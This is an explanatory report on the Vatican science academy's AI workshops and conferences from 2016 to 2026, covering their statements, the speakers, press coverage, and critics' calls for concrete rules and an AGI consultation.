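# The Vatican science academy's AI workshops: how they were received and what they influenced

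## What were the academy's AI meetings, and what did they conclude?

The Pontifical Academy of Sciences is the Vatican's scientific academy. Pope Pius XI gave it its present form in 1936, and its members are scientists from around the world, of any faith or none. Since 2016 it has invited AI researchers, neuroscientists, philosophers and others to a few meetings on artificial intelligence. The main ones were a workshop in 2016, a conference on AI and robotics in 2019 and a conference on AI and children in 2025. The academy also devoted part of its 2024 general assembly to AI. Stephen Hawking, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Yann LeCun of Facebook signed the 2016 workshop's recommendations.

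### The academy and its neighbours

The Pontifical Academy of Sciences (2025) describes itself as an institution of the Vatican "under the ruling Pope", with a council, a president and a chancellor. It has up to 80 members, who serve for life. They elect new members for their scientific work and moral character, and the pope then appoints them. Werner Arber, a Nobel laureate who was president during the 2016 workshop, was the first Protestant in the role. Joachim von Braun, an agricultural economist, succeeded him in 2017, and the present chancellor is Cardinal Peter Turkson. The academy is based in Casina Pio IV, a villa in the Vatican Gardens.

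Catholic Culture's September 2026 news item *Pope Leo calls for 'responsible and discerning approach' to AI, climate change* describes the academy as an "advisory body", so everything it publishes on AI should be read as advice. After a workshop, the participants usually issue a short final statement of findings and recommendations. The statement doesn't bind governments or companies, and it becomes Church teaching only if a pope chooses to take it up.

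Two other Vatican academies with confusingly similar names also work on AI. The Pontifical Academy of Social Sciences covers economics, law and the social sciences. It shares its chancellor, Turkson, with the science academy and co-organised the 2019 conference. The Pontifical Academy for Life is a bioethics body with its own president, and its AI work is separate. In January 2019, four months before the science academy's robotics conference, it presented plans for an assembly on robots and health, which the Holy See Press Office's *Press Conference for the Presentation of the Letter of the Holy Father* (2019) lists under the title "Roboethics". The Press Office's *Press Conference for the presentation of the Workshop and Assembly* (2020) announced the Academy for Life's workshop on "the 'good' algorithm", held on 26 and 27 February 2020. That workshop led to the academy's Rome Call for AI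 Ethics, a voluntary set of principles whose first signatories included Microsoft and IBM. People often have the Rome Call in mind when they speak of "the Vatican" and AI.

The Jesuit magazine America (2021) undercounted the Vatican's AI meetings. It called a conference in Rome on AI and the human person "the second event at the Vatican to focus on artificial intelligence" and counted the February 2020 workshop as the first, omitting the academy's 2016 workshop and the joint conference of 2019.

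The Vatican's own administration keeps the three apart. It set up a commission in 2026 to coordinate its various offices on AI, and the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development's *The Interdicasterial Commission on Artificial Intelligence Meets for the First Time* (2026) lists the three academies as separate participants in the opening meeting of 17 June. (A dicastery is a Vatican department.)

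### The 2016 workshop

The workshop "Power and Limits of Artificial Intelligence" ran on 30 November and 1 December 2016. It appears in some later lists as "Power and Limitations". Angelus News (2016) reported that Hawking, Hassabis and LeCun were among the scheduled speakers, and all three names are on the Pontifical Academy of Sciences' *Final Statement of the Workshop* (2016).

Twenty people signed. (The list has 21 entries because the Harvard psychologist Elizabeth Spelke is on it twice.) Nine of them held posts in neuroscience, psychology or cognitive science, among them Stanislas Dehaene of the Collège de France and Josh Tenenbaum of MIT. The signatories also included the philosophers Patricia Churchland and Laurie Ann Paul and the mathematician Cédric Villani. Three worked mainly on AI: Hassabis, LeCun, who was then Facebook's director of AI research, and Manuela Veloso, who headed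 the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. Nobody signed on behalf of an AI safety group or gave an affiliation in economics or law. The mix of signatories probably helps explain why the text is precise about how machine abilities compare with human ones but rather loose about labour markets.

The statement is short and has four parts. In the part on current trends, the signatories listed research "in areas that define us as humans", such as language, setting goals, and one-shot learning (learning from a single example). They wrote that progress was impressive, but they saw no evidence that a "run-away intelligence" with its own will was about to appear. They added that AI was still far from human and had no overarching mathematical framework.

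That is a claim about timing and about the AI of late 2016. The signatories did not argue that a run-away intelligence was impossible, and they gave no estimate of when one might arrive. In their introduction, they even wrote that a long-term trend towards automation "may ultimately challenge the place of humans in society". So the text does not quite put the academy's participants on record as either dismissing AI risk or being alarmed by it.

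The signatories listed familiar benefits. AI might help with energy management and ecology, where there is too much data for people to digest, and might advance medicine through robotics and brain-computer interfaces. They also hoped that a better understanding of how people learn would change education, which fits a group with so many cognitive scientists.

They were blunter about the dangers. They wrote that "Millions of jobs are being lost to computerized devices", without giving a figure or a source, and expected gaps in income and knowledge to widen as a result. They warned that if companies owned the AI, the money it earned might not reach everyone else, and that military use might start a new and costly arms race. They also worried about the unknown effect of intelligent assistants on children's developing brains, and about people losing the motivation to do things that AI does better.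 All of these harms come from the way people use or own AI, not from a system escaping control.

The recommendations start with a general appeal to direct AI to the greater good and a call for governments to manage "a major industrial revolution". The signatories placed the primary responsibility for safety on scientists and engineers. They welcomed some companies' in-house ethics and safety boards but thought them insufficient, and called for "external civil boards" to evaluate all technologies, including military ones, repeatedly and publicly. This is a fairly strong request for a text with signatories from two of the largest AI developers.

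The signatories asked for special attention to value functions, the quantities that designers program an AI system to maximise, because these "may have unexpected biases or inhuman consequences". This concern, which they covered in one sentence, is close to what AI safety researchers call the alignment problem, the difficulty of specifying a goal so that a system pursuing it does what its makers intended. The signatories also suggested that, just as cars go through crash tests, ethical and safety tests "could become a prerequisite" for releasing software. These might cover social impact or racial prejudice, for example. They did not say who would run the tests, what would count as passing or who would stop a product that failed.

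### The 2019 conference and the book of 2021

The academy returned to the subject on 16 and 17 May 2019 with "Robotics, AI and Humanity: Science, Ethics and Policy", a conference at Casina Pio IV. This time it had agreed to run the event jointly with the Pontifical Academy of Social Sciences, according to the organisers' note, reproduced by FIAMC, the international federation of Catholic doctors' associations. The programme was therefore wider than in 2016. *Vatican conference on robotics and artificial intelligence* (Gomes, 2019), a report for the Vatican's news service, listed medicine, employment, transport, manufacturing, agriculture and armed conflict among the topics. The organisers also wanted to know how relations between people and robots might differ between rich and poor countries, between town and countryside, and between young and old.

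War got more attention at this conference than before. Angela Kane, a senior fellow at the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP), called in her speech for AI to be regulated in several fields. VCDNP's *Robotics, AI, and Humanity* (2019) reports that she wanted rules against lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, and against the political use of people's personal data. She also wanted governments and others to agree on common definitions and then on "red lines" that no state or non-state actor should cross. These were one speaker's proposals, which may differ from the conference's collective conclusions.

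The participants issued a concluding statement, and much of its substance seems to have gone into *Robotics, AI, and Humanity* (von Braun, Archer and colleagues, 2021), an open-access book from Springer Nature. Two of its four editors were von Braun and Marcelo Sánchez Sorondo, Turkson's predecessor as chancellor. The book's opening chapter draws partly on the statement, so it is a reasonable guide to what the conference added, though its wording may differ from what the participants agreed in May 2019.

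The book has sections on the foundations of AI, work and society, military conflict, and ethics and religion. Its contributors disagreed, most of all about consciousness. Dehaene and his co-authors distinguished two computations in the brain, one that selects information and broadcasts it widely, and one that monitors the brain's own processing. They argued that a machine with both would behave as though it were conscious. Wolf Singer, a neuroscientist and fellow signatory of 2016, thought it too early to discuss whether artificial systems could have conscious or intentional functions. The philosopher Markus Gabriel said they could not, since he takes consciousness to be a feature of how animals relate to their environment. Most contributors did agree that robots are not persons and should not have rights, though the sociologist Margaret Archer, another of the editors, made a case for friendship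 between humans and AI robots.

The 2021 chapter repeats whole sentences from the 2016 statement. It keeps the list of research areas "that define us as humans" and the warning about children's brains almost word for word. Because the two texts share these sentences, the changes around them are revealing.

In 2016 the list of research areas was followed by the reassurance about run-away intelligence. In 2021 the same list is followed by a remark that AI agents now perform outstandingly at tasks people had thought intractable, and that ethical and safety questions have become pressing. The warning about jobs, by contrast, is weaker in 2021. The claim that millions of jobs "are being lost" has become a claim that they "may be lost", and the chapter adds that reliable estimates are lacking and that robots could also increase the demand for labour by making production cheaper. This describes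 the evidence better, and probably reflects the economists' influence.

The policy proposals became more definite. The 2016 signatories had worried that companies would keep the revenues of AI, and the later chapter suggests sharing them by taxing robots and spending some of the money on retraining workers. The reasoning is that states tax human labour directly but not robot labour, and companies can set the cost of robots against their tax bills, so the tax system in effect subsidises replacing people. Scientists and engineers had earlier been given a "primary responsibility"; by 2021, the proposal was that developers' responsibility to build trustworthy and controllable systems should ideally become a legal obligation.

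The largest difference is on weapons. In 2016 there was a warning about an arms race and a request that civil boards look at military technology. The 2021 chapter says that, given present technical competence and for the foreseeable future, nobody should deploy lethal autonomous weapons that work unsupervised. It calls for international standards covering military planning, cyberattack and every kind of battlefield, and it rejects the fear of falling behind rivals as an excuse for cutting short safety research and testing. This is closer to Kane's position but narrower than a permanent ban, because it rests partly on the state of the technology, and a government could argue in a few years that the technology had improved.

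### The 2024 plenary and the 2025 conference on children

The academy's whole membership meets in a plenary session every two years. The plenary of 23 to 25 September 2024 covered AI and the Anthropocene, the period in which human activity has come to dominate the Earth's environment. The programme, the Pontifical Academy of Sciences' *Science for Sustainability and Wellbeing in the Anthropocene* (2024), lists one session devoted to AI, late on the second day, and includes AI in several others on medicine, marine science and indigenous knowledge. Hassabis, by then a member of the academy, was to speak on using AI to speed up scientific discovery. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University whom the programme lists as Maria Dignum, was to speak on looking beyond the hype.

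The organisers aimed to discuss "regulatory options to address risks", among many other topics. Pope Francis also raised regulation in the address he prepared for the members (Holy See Press Office, *Audience with the participants in the Plenary Assembly*, 2024). He wrote that he was pleased the academy was working "to propose appropriate regulations" for AI, but did not say what they were. The programme and the address set out intentions, so neither is evidence of new conclusions on the scale of those of 2016 or 2019.

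On the plenary's first evening, a panel on AI ethics and regulation was held at the Jesuit headquarters near the Vatican. The academy's programme credits the French and German embassies to the Holy See as organisers and the academy as one collaborator, though *The future of the planet and the challenges of artificial intelligence* (Tridente, 2024) reported the panel as part of the assembly. Hassabis and the chemist Frances Arnold, also a member of the academy, spoke there alongside Paul Nemitz of the European Commission.

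The academy clearly led "Risks and Opportunities of AI for Children", held six months later on 21 and 22 March 2025. Giribaldi's *Vatican to host event on 'Risks and Opportunities of AI for children'* names the partners as the World Childhood Foundation, a charity founded by Queen Silvia of Sweden, and a safeguarding institute of the Pontifical Gregorian University in Rome. At the press conference beforehand, Turkson argued that states had a responsibility to keep AI from remaining only "in private hands". Von Braun spoke of social media addiction, breaches of privacy and companies that manipulate children's preferences for profit. He saw the academy's role as bringing politicians and technology companies into the same conversation.

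The meeting took place behind closed doors at Casina Pio IV. An envoy of the Order of Malta, a Catholic order with its own diplomatic service, took part, and the fullest account of the result is the Order's *Participation in the Risks and Opportunities of AI for Children Summit* (2025). It describes the main outcome as a joint declaration "defining the responsibilities of each of the parties involved". That would go further than the signatories did in 2016, when they addressed governments and engineers in general terms. But the account doesn't quote the declaration or list who agreed to it, so it doesn't show whether any technology company accepted a specific duty.

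### Doubtful cases and other people's meetings

A March 2018 workshop on "Artificial Intelligence and Democracy" is sometimes counted among the academy's AI meetings. The evidence for it is one sentence at the end of Gomes's 2019 report, which mentions the workshop straight after the academy's 2016 meeting but names no organiser. ICN's *Vatican conference on robotics and artificial intelligence* repeats the sentence, but it is a reprint and adds no support. When the academy described its earlier work on AI and related themes for the 2024 plenary, it listed a working group on big data from November 2015, the 2016 workshop and the 2019 conference, but nothing from 2018. The workshop may well have happened, but the evidence is too weak to count it as the academy's.

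In 2026 the nearest thing to an academy meeting on AI was again a plenary, held in late September on "The Future of Science in a Changing World". Leo XIV began his address, *To the Members of the Pontifical Academy of Sciences* (2026), with AI. He hoped for advances in medicine and in food and energy systems, and warned of surveillance, autonomous weapons and the energy and water that AI consumes. He quoted repeatedly from *Magnifica Humanitas*, his May 2026 encyclical (a major teaching letter from a pope), which was the first devoted to AI. He then discussed climate change and welcomed the academy's summits on climate resilience. Five weeks later he gave a speech entirely about AI, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (Leo XIV, 2026), to participants in a meeting of the Pontifical Academy for Life. That academy had already held an AI conference with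 the consulting firm Deloitte in May (Rome Call for AI Ethics, *Archbishop Pegoraro*, 2026).

The science academy did not organise every AI meeting held at its villa, Casina Pio IV. Judges and legal scholars met there on 4 and 5 March 2025, less than three weeks before the conference on children, for the Pontifical Academy of Social Sciences' *Artificial Intelligence, Justice, and Democracy* (2025). That October, the social sciences academy sponsored a two-day meeting on AI and social justice with Notre Dame Law School, as the magazine Arc reported. In September 2026, the International Center for Consciousness Studies, founded by the technology entrepreneur Dmitry Volkov, held one day of its annual conference at Casina Pio IV and the others elsewhere in Rome. ICN's *AI will provide 'an explosion of creativity, but brakes are needed'* described this as a conference that "the Vatican hosts".

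Press reports disagree about who organised two AI conferences in 2024, one in May and one in October. The academy's plenary programme lists its workshops from June 2022 to May 2024, on subjects from cancer treatment to quantum computing, and the only entry for that May is a climate meeting with the Pontifical Academy of Social Sciences. An AI conference would have suited the plenary's theme and should have been listed, so the academy probably did not organise one that month. The programme predates the October conference, whose organiser remains unknown.

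## How did AI researchers and journalists respond?

Almost all the comments by AI researchers on the academy's meetings come from people who spoke at them. They praised the Church's interest in AI more than the academy's conclusions. Catholic media did most of the reporting, and the AI safety community seems to have taken almost no notice of the 2016 and 2019 meetings.

### What the speakers said in 2016

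Elise Harris of Catholic News Agency interviewed several speakers at the 2016 workshop, and Angelus News republished her report in full. Hassabis had spoken on the first day about moving towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. He told Harris it was "really interesting" that Catholics were taking an interest, and thought the Church could help start a debate about what AI would do to society. In Rome Reports' *Vatican analyzes the difference between humans and robots amidst AI advancements* (2016), he said that this was his second visit and that the debate should happen "on a wider scale".

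Hassabis praised the Church's curiosity but didn't mention anything he had learned at the workshop or anything DeepMind would do differently because of it. He spent most of the interview on his own work: the ethics board he had set up at DeepMind, how Google's software sorted photos, and the energy DeepMind's systems saved in Google's data centres. He thought technologies were neutral in themselves and that everything depended on how people used them.

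Dehaene, who was already a member of the academy, spoke on the second day about whether machines could be conscious. His comments to Harris were about AI rather than the workshop. He said scientists now understood enough about what happens in the brain when it becomes aware of a piece of information to model the process, but whether a computer could do the same was still an open question. He didn't know whether AI had a limit. He also wanted "ethical controls in the machines", so that they would respect the law and morality, and called this "an extremely important goal that has not been achieved yet". He worried that people might build a system full of machines that don't share human intuitions about what a better world would be.

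LeCun didn't comment on the workshop either. He talked about the roughly one billion photos that Facebook users uploaded every day, about self-driving cars, and about prototype systems that beat radiologists at spotting tumours. Asked about ethics, he separated short-term concerns from long-term ones such as robots taking over the world. He said the long-term ones didn't worry him yet because nobody had technology anywhere near powerful enough, and that the pressing job was to make existing systems safer and more reliable. His answer helps to explain the final statement, in which the signatories saw no sign of an imminent "run-away intelligence" but gave little reasoning. He and Dehaene both signed it, though they apparently differed on how much the long-term problem mattered.

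The interviews also help explain why the Pontifical Academy of Sciences' final statement praised industry. The statement welcomed companies' in-house ethics boards and their decisions to join non-profit organisations that develop best practices. Shortly before, Hassabis had told a reporter about an in-house ethics board, and LeCun had told Harris about a forum on the responsible use of AI that he had helped to set up, with Facebook, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM as its founders. The two men from industry seem to have got their own initiatives into the text, although they also signed its demand for outside scrutiny.

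John Donoghue, a neuroscientist who uses brain signals to restore some movement to people with strokes or spinal injuries, came closest among the speakers to saying that the workshop itself would achieve something. He asked Rome Reports' viewers to imagine someone 80 per cent human and 20 per cent machine, and then the reverse. Speaking while the workshop was still going on, he hoped its discussions would "help begin to resolve" such dilemmas, and he thought the time to have them was before the technology arrived.

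Other favourable remarks came from inside the institution. Two days before the workshop, Francis (2016) called it "appassionante", or fascinating, in an address to the academy's members. Arber told Harris that AI wasn't his field but that the academy ought to have a voice in the discussion. Hassabis was an outsider at the time, but he became a member in March 2024, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Resignations and Appointments* (2024). The compliments may be sincere, but guests and hosts rarely criticise a meeting to a reporter covering it, so their praise is weak evidence that the meeting was good.

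### The academy as a convener

Hassabis's wish for a wider debate is one version of a broader argument that the academy is useful because of the people it can bring together. Hans Zollner, a Jesuit whose institute co-organised the 2025 conference on children, made this argument most directly. At the press conference beforehand, he said that the Church "has a unique convening power" and that no single player could deal with AI and the dignity of children. His remarks appear in USCCB's *Speakers*, a Catholic News Service report on the US bishops' conference website.

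Part of the case for the academy is that it has no AI product to sell. McLellan (2024), in *Tech leaders discuss AI and well-being at Vatican conference*, quoted two speakers who made a similar point about religion in general. The economist Dennis Snower said that business interests largely drove AI and that faith could help people take a wider view. Ketan Patel, who runs the investment firm Greater Pacific Capital, said that faith leaders "have a perspective beyond the motives of commerce". They were speaking in May 2024 at a conference that the academy hosted in its headquarters but probably didn't organise.

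The 2016 list of signatories only partly supports the point. Just two of the twenty, Hassabis and LeCun, worked for companies, and both also gave university affiliations. But they were two of the three signatories who worked mainly on AI. Although the academy had nothing to sell, it relied heavily on people with commercial interests for its knowledge of the state of the technology. The Church isn't disinterested on every subject, either. Zollner acknowledged this when he said it had a part to play in protecting children "even with all the history of abuse".

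The academy's reach outside the field is easier to show. The 2016 signatories already came from several disciplines, and the 2019 conference drew a wider range of people. The book that von Braun, Archer and colleagues edited afterwards gives an idea of that range, though it isn't an attendance list. Frank Pasquale, a legal scholar, wrote about machines that judge people in finance, insurance and property. Maximo Torero covered food security, Aimee van Wynsberghe asked who is responsible for what robots do, and the technology investor Kai-Fu Lee contributed a plan for living alongside AI. A chapter on designing battlefield robots comes just before one on the ethics of using them. These people might not otherwise have met, but nearly all of them were already experts in something. The meetings therefore broadened a discussion among specialists, which falls some way short of the public debate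 Hassabis had in mind.

The evidence is weakest for the idea that the academy brings companies together with their critics. Nobody from an AI safety group signed in 2016, and the philosophers and psychologists who did were not really opponents of Google or Facebook. In 2025 the organisers did criticise the industry. Zollner complained that technology companies "make enormous mountains of money" but don't invest enough in young people's safety, while Britta Holmberg of the World Childhood Foundation said that working with those companies was "really crucial". Nover, in *The Vatican wants to protect children from AI dangers*, mentions "tech experts" among those present but names no company. Turkson's example of the Church talking to Silicon Valley was the Minerva Dialogues, a separate series of meetings in Rome.

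A conference at Casina Pio IV on 24 and 25 October 2024 fits the description better. Speakers on the first day included Taylor Black, a director of AI at Microsoft, and Max Tegmark, who wanted companies to stop developing their most ambitious systems. Black praised the Church as "the only place where the person is really understood". The academy regularly invites cognitive scientists, which suggests that it thinks others understand the person too. It isn't clear that the academy organised this conference, so the event shows at most that the building is a good place for such an encounter.

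### Tegmark's pause and Ruan's question

Tegmark is a professor at MIT and president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on reducing existential risks from technology. In a speech on 24 October, he said that nobody yet knew how to control AGI or superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). He wanted the Church to press for a pause on both "at least until maybe one day someone will figure out" how to control or align them, according to a Catholic News Service report on the Diocese of Scranton's website.

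He cited human cloning as a precedent. He argued that people could have made a great deal of money from it, but that the Catholic Church opposed it, every country is against it and it is illegal everywhere, so there is no cloning problem today. He concluded that the Church could offer the same "clear moral leadership" on AI.

The comparison is a decent reply to the view that somebody will inevitably build whatever is profitable, but it is weaker evidence of what the Church can achieve. Tegmark's claim about the law was too strong, since the United States had no federal ban on human cloning when he spoke, though some states had banned it. Even where bans exist, the Church was one of many opponents. Governments and scientists had their own objections, including the danger to any child born this way, and Tegmark gave no evidence that the Church's opposition was decisive.

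AGI also differs greatly from cloning, which never had an industry like today's AI industry behind it. McLellan noted that AGI was already a central goal for OpenAI, Meta and Google, so a pause would mean stopping work in which companies had invested enormous sums. AGI is also much harder to define than a cloned human. OpenAI defines it as a system that outperforms people at "most economically valuable work", while the report of Tegmark's speech describes it as surpassing human abilities across many tasks. A system could meet one definition before the other, and a pause would need a threshold that regulators could check.

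The Church regards human cloning as wrong in itself, so a pope can condemn it without waiting for laboratory results. Tegmark was asking for a different kind of objection, because a pause until AI is controllable depends on a technical judgement that could change. Someone would have to tell the pope when the problem had been solved, or whether a company's claim to have solved it was believable, and a scientific academy could help with that. Tegmark's case is therefore a better argument for the Church taking expert advice on AGI than for expecting its opposition to work.

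Five months earlier, at the May 2024 conference, Keyun Ruan, a chief information security officer at Google's parent company Alphabet, had asked, "Why do we need AGI?" She said the world had never really discussed what AGI was for, and questioned whether anyone should build something more intelligent than people when society wasn't ready. She also complained that companies were investing hugely in AGI and far less in alignment, ethics or human flourishing. She wanted to "get the equation balanced before we race into AGI".

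Eight years earlier, Hassabis had described in the same villa how his Google laboratory hoped to reach AGI. That makes Ruan's question striking, but she spoke as one executive and not for Alphabet, and she didn't call for the pause that Tegmark wanted. More funding for alignment might have satisfied her. She also wasn't typical of the industry speakers. Janet Adams of SingularityNET, a marketplace for AI algorithms, called AGI's potential for good "unparalleled" and was mainly concerned with who would build it and with what values.

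### Who covered the meetings

Catholic and other Christian outlets provided nearly all the coverage of the 2016 workshop. Besides Angelus News, the Catholic Register in Canada reprinted Harris's story. CathNews NZ (2016) shortened it to a few lines around a quotation from Hassabis, whom it identified only as "one of the attendees". Searches in English, French and Italian found no report in a general newspaper.

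Reporters were more interested in the guests than in the recommendations. Catholic News Agency's *Artificial Intelligence*, a page listing its stories on the subject, gives Harris's headline as "Stephen Hawking and other experts weigh in on limits" of AI at the Vatican. Harris didn't quote Hawking, and her story misspells his name as "Stephen Hawkins". It came out on 4 December, three days after the date on the final statement, but didn't mention the statement or its proposals for external boards and safety tests. Premier Christian News' *Pope congratulates Stephen Hawking* also reported on his visit, but it covered the academy's plenary session earlier that week and concentrated on climate change.

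The 2019 conference received even less coverage. Gomes wrote for the Vatican's news service and drew on the organisers' note. His article went online at 11:37 on the first morning, so he couldn't have reported what the participants concluded. Independent Catholic News reprinted it. The VCDNP publicised the speech by its own fellow, Angela Kane. A few searches found no account in a general outlet.

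Reporters were interested in the Vatican and robots that year. In February, Giangravè wrote a long and lively report, *Enthusiasm, Anxiety Percolate at Vatican Conference on Robotics and AI*, on the Pontifical Academy for Life's robotics workshop. She could describe a hall of more than 400 people and a Japanese inventor who had built a robot copy of himself and was happy to talk to reporters afterwards. The science academy's conference in May had serious speakers on war and employment, but it may have been less appealing to the press.

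In 2025 the academy held a press conference before its meeting on children, which helped it get coverage. Catholic News Service reported it at some length, and Nover wrote a short item for GZERO Media, a general outlet that covers world politics. Both used von Braun's line that child protection was now a "war" on two fronts, one against abusers whom children meet in person and the other against AI-enabled abuse on a huge scale. The USCCB version also includes his proposal that every national bishops' conference set up an AI council of scientists and practitioners to advise bishops, much as the pontifical academies advise the pope. But the Catholic News Service reporter was writing before the meeting had finished, and Nover, who wrote the following week, didn't say what the participants had agreed. Readers had to get that from the Order of Malta, which had taken part.

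General media pay more attention when someone famous is involved. Malay Mail (2024) reported the appointment of Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, on the day it was announced, and presented it as part of the pope's effort "to influence the expansion of the technology". The article's first sentence was about Hassabis, although the new members also included the Nobel prize-winning physicists Andrea Ghez and Didier Queloz.

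### The AI safety community

People already working on the dangers of advanced AI probably had the most reason to care about the 2016 statement, which commented on run-away intelligence and value functions. A short search of AI safety forums found no discussion of the statement from the time, and none of the 2019 conference.

Bensinger (2016), in *MIRI December 2016 Newsletter*, didn't mention the academy's statement when he rounded up the month's news for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations, three weeks after the workshop. He reported that two safety researchers were joining DeepMind and that DeepMind had released a research platform. He also linked to a dispute about what AI experts thought of superintelligence, in which Stuart Russell and Allan Dafoe criticised an inaccurate summary of a survey. The academy's statement would have fitted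 with these items, since the head of DeepMind had signed it and it dealt with the same question. Bensinger may not have known about it, or he may have thought that a page of general recommendations added little to what his readers knew.

Safety groups have shown more interest in the Vatican since then, but in other events. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute told its subscribers about AI talks at the World Meeting on Human Fraternity, where its president, Tegmark, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio signed an appeal to Pope Leo. Its June 2026 newsletter, titled "Pope Leo XIV on AI", covered the pope's encyclical.

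## What have critics found wanting, and how strong is their case?

Few people have published criticism of the academy's AI meetings. Most critics whose complaints might apply to the meetings were writing about the Vatican as a whole or about the Rome Call, which belongs to the Pontifical Academy for Life. Their complaint about vagueness fits the academy's 2016 statement well. The academy has also published little on AGI, so those who want it to do more have a reasonable case. There is less evidence that the academy is too close to the AI industry.

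### Vague recommendations

Robert Hart's *The race to AGI-pill the pope* (The Verge, December 2025) quotes Taylor Black, a Microsoft director who spoke at Casina Pio IV in October 2024, as calling most talk about AI in Rome very "high level". He meant that speakers tend to stay with familiar Catholic themes such as human dignity and avoid more concrete matters. He was talking about Rome in general and didn't single out the academy.

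The Pontifical Academy of Sciences' 2016 statement is a good test of the charge, because a definite recommendation should at least make clear who ought to do what. It contains six requests.

| Request | Who should act | What they should do |
|---|---|---|
| Direct AI to the greater good | No one in particular | Nothing specific |
| Manage an industrial revolution | Governments | Take "new measures" |
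| Make AI safe and use it well | Scientists and engineers | Try "actively" |
| Evaluate all technologies, including military ones | External civil boards | Carry out repeated, public evaluations |
| Watch the value functions that AI optimises | No one in particular | Pay "special attention" |
| Test software before its release | No one in particular | Check for social impact or racial prejudice, for example |

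The signatories specified both who should act and what they should do only in their request for external boards. Even there, they didn't say who would appoint the boards or what should follow a bad evaluation. Asking the boards to run the tests would have made the text much more definite.

In their defence, it is hard to get neuroscientists, philosophers and senior researchers from two rival companies to agree on anything detailed in two days. John Slattery and Joseph Vukov, two Catholic scholars who work on AI, have little patience with such agreement. They criticised Pope Francis's June 2024 speech to the G7 leaders in an early 2025 article for the magazine America, writing that people who draw no lines that others are unwilling to cross have probably played it safe. They thought his call for a ban on fully autonomous weapons was relatively uncontroversial, and they saw more danger in the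 partly autonomous systems already in use. Their objection applies to the academy too, since the firmest demand in its 2021 chapter also concerned weapons that work unsupervised.

The 2016 text isn't unusually vague for its kind, though. Slattery and Vukov also complained about the Center for AI Safety's May 2023 statement, a single sentence that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority" without saying how to do it. The 2016 text's idea of crash tests for software is fairly concrete by comparison.

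There is also a case for speaking in general terms. At the October 2024 conference, a Dominican priest who works with technology companies said that people in the industry usually judge an action by whether it is legal. He argued that the Church could change how they approach the ethics of technology by adding "some drops of this virtue ethics" to their thinking. He may well be right about individuals, but McLellan reported no example of a product that had changed as a result.

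Black did make exceptions for the Builders AI Forum, which is for people who make AI products for the Church, and for Humanity 2.0, a nonprofit that he said "really turned into" Builders. Both seem to have met in the academy's villa. A Humanity 2.0 programme shows that the nonprofit held the May 2024 conference where Keyun Ruan asked why anyone needed AGI. The October 2024 conference was probably the first Builders forum, since Boston College's *Builders Artificial Intelligence Forum* reports that the forum's second meeting followed one at the academy the year before. So some of the more concrete discussion in Rome has taken place at the academy, but outsiders probably organised it.

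### Levin's campaign for a consultation on AGI

John-Clark Levin, research lead at the futurist Ray Kurzweil's laboratory, Kurzweil Technologies, thinks the Vatican is missing the most important part of the subject. According to Hart, Levin attended an AI ethics conference at the academy shortly after Leo's election in May 2025 and met others there who wanted the Vatican to take AGI seriously.

Hart doesn't name the conference, and searches have not identified it. The academy's own meeting on children took place in March, before the election. A Rome conference on AI and corporate governance was closer in time, but it met in a government ministry and the Apostolic Palace on 19 and 20 June, according to Leo XIV's *Message of Pope Leo XIV to Participants in the Second Annual Conference* (2025). The Pontifical Academy of Social Sciences met with Notre Dame at Casina Pio IV, but the dates given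 in Notre Dame Law School's *Notre Dame Faculty Contribute to Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence at the Vatican*, 16 and 17 October, seem too late. Levin may have gone to an outside group's event at Casina Pio IV.

When Levin got home, he began assembling a network of about three dozen academics, scientists, policy researchers and priests, whom he half-jokingly calls the "AI Avengers". They meet online to plan how to get the Vatican's attention and to explain the science to priests. Levin says his first task is to "AGI pill" the Vatican, using Silicon Valley slang for persuading someone that AGI is a real and possibly imminent prospect.

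He wants a formal scientific consultation on AGI with experts from around the world, probably under the Pontifical Academy of Sciences or the Pontifical Academy of Social Sciences. He says he isn't suggesting new theology. The Vatican would only have to accept that AGI is possible and may come soon, and then study the consequences. He objects to treating AGI as one topic within AI, which he compares to studying the Industrial Revolution by looking only at the spinning jenny, an early textile machine. He also worries about delay, since a consultation would take a long time to prepare and he thinks severe danger may be only several years away.

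Levin returned to Rome in November 2025 for the Builders forum. The official workshops covered subjects such as healthcare, education and robotics, and he arranged a dinner and a seminar on AGI alongside them. More people wanted to come to the dinner than the venue could hold. Someone at the seminar offered him a spare place at a group audience with Leo later that week. Levin took a one-page letter that praised the pope's work on AI, asked for the consultation and offered help from people who study AGI. He had hoped for a few words with Leo, but the Vatican merged two groups and moved them to a larger room, so he gave the letter to one of the pope's secretaries. He told Hart he didn't have high hopes of getting more than a form reply.

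His longer-term aims are much more ambitious. In Catholic Futurist's podcast episode *Can the Pope stop the AI arms race?*, he says he would like Leo to mediate between the United States and China. He doubts they will stop racing towards AGI, but he thinks even rivals could give up the riskiest development practices if each had reasonable confidence in the other. He also wants the Church to call for international democratic control of AGI, because he thinks no single government has the right to decide what risks eight billion people should run. William Jones of the Future of Life Institute, another guest, asked whether the pope has enough trust in China for that role.

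Someone could think all of that unrealistic and still support the consultation, because Levin only has to show that AGI might arrive and would matter a great deal if it did. The academy is also a sensible place to hold it, since Hassabis is a member. It has known about the subject since at least 2016, when Hassabis spoke there about his route to AGI and the signatories wrote one sentence about run-away intelligence. Leo XIV did not include AGI when he listed risks of AI for the academy's members in September 2026.

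Slattery and Vukov would probably disagree with Levin about priorities. They see talk of "strong" or "general" AI as part of a global marketing effort, and they want the Church to deal with harms that people already suffer, such as deepfakes and false arrests based on facial recognition. But the academy holds workshops on many subjects at once, so one on AGI need not have displaced its meeting on children. The point about marketing is harder for Levin to answer. AI companies might welcome a Vatican event that treated their goal as nearly achieved, so much would depend on whether the academy also invited sceptics.

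A few searches found no AGI consultation by either academy since Levin delivered his letter. Both academies belong to the commission on AI that the Vatican set up in May 2026. Its founding act, published by the Holy See Press Office (2026), refers to AI's potential effects "on humanity as a whole", a phrase broad enough to include AGI. But the commission exists to help Vatican offices work together, according to the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development, whereas Levin wants outside scientists to study one question.

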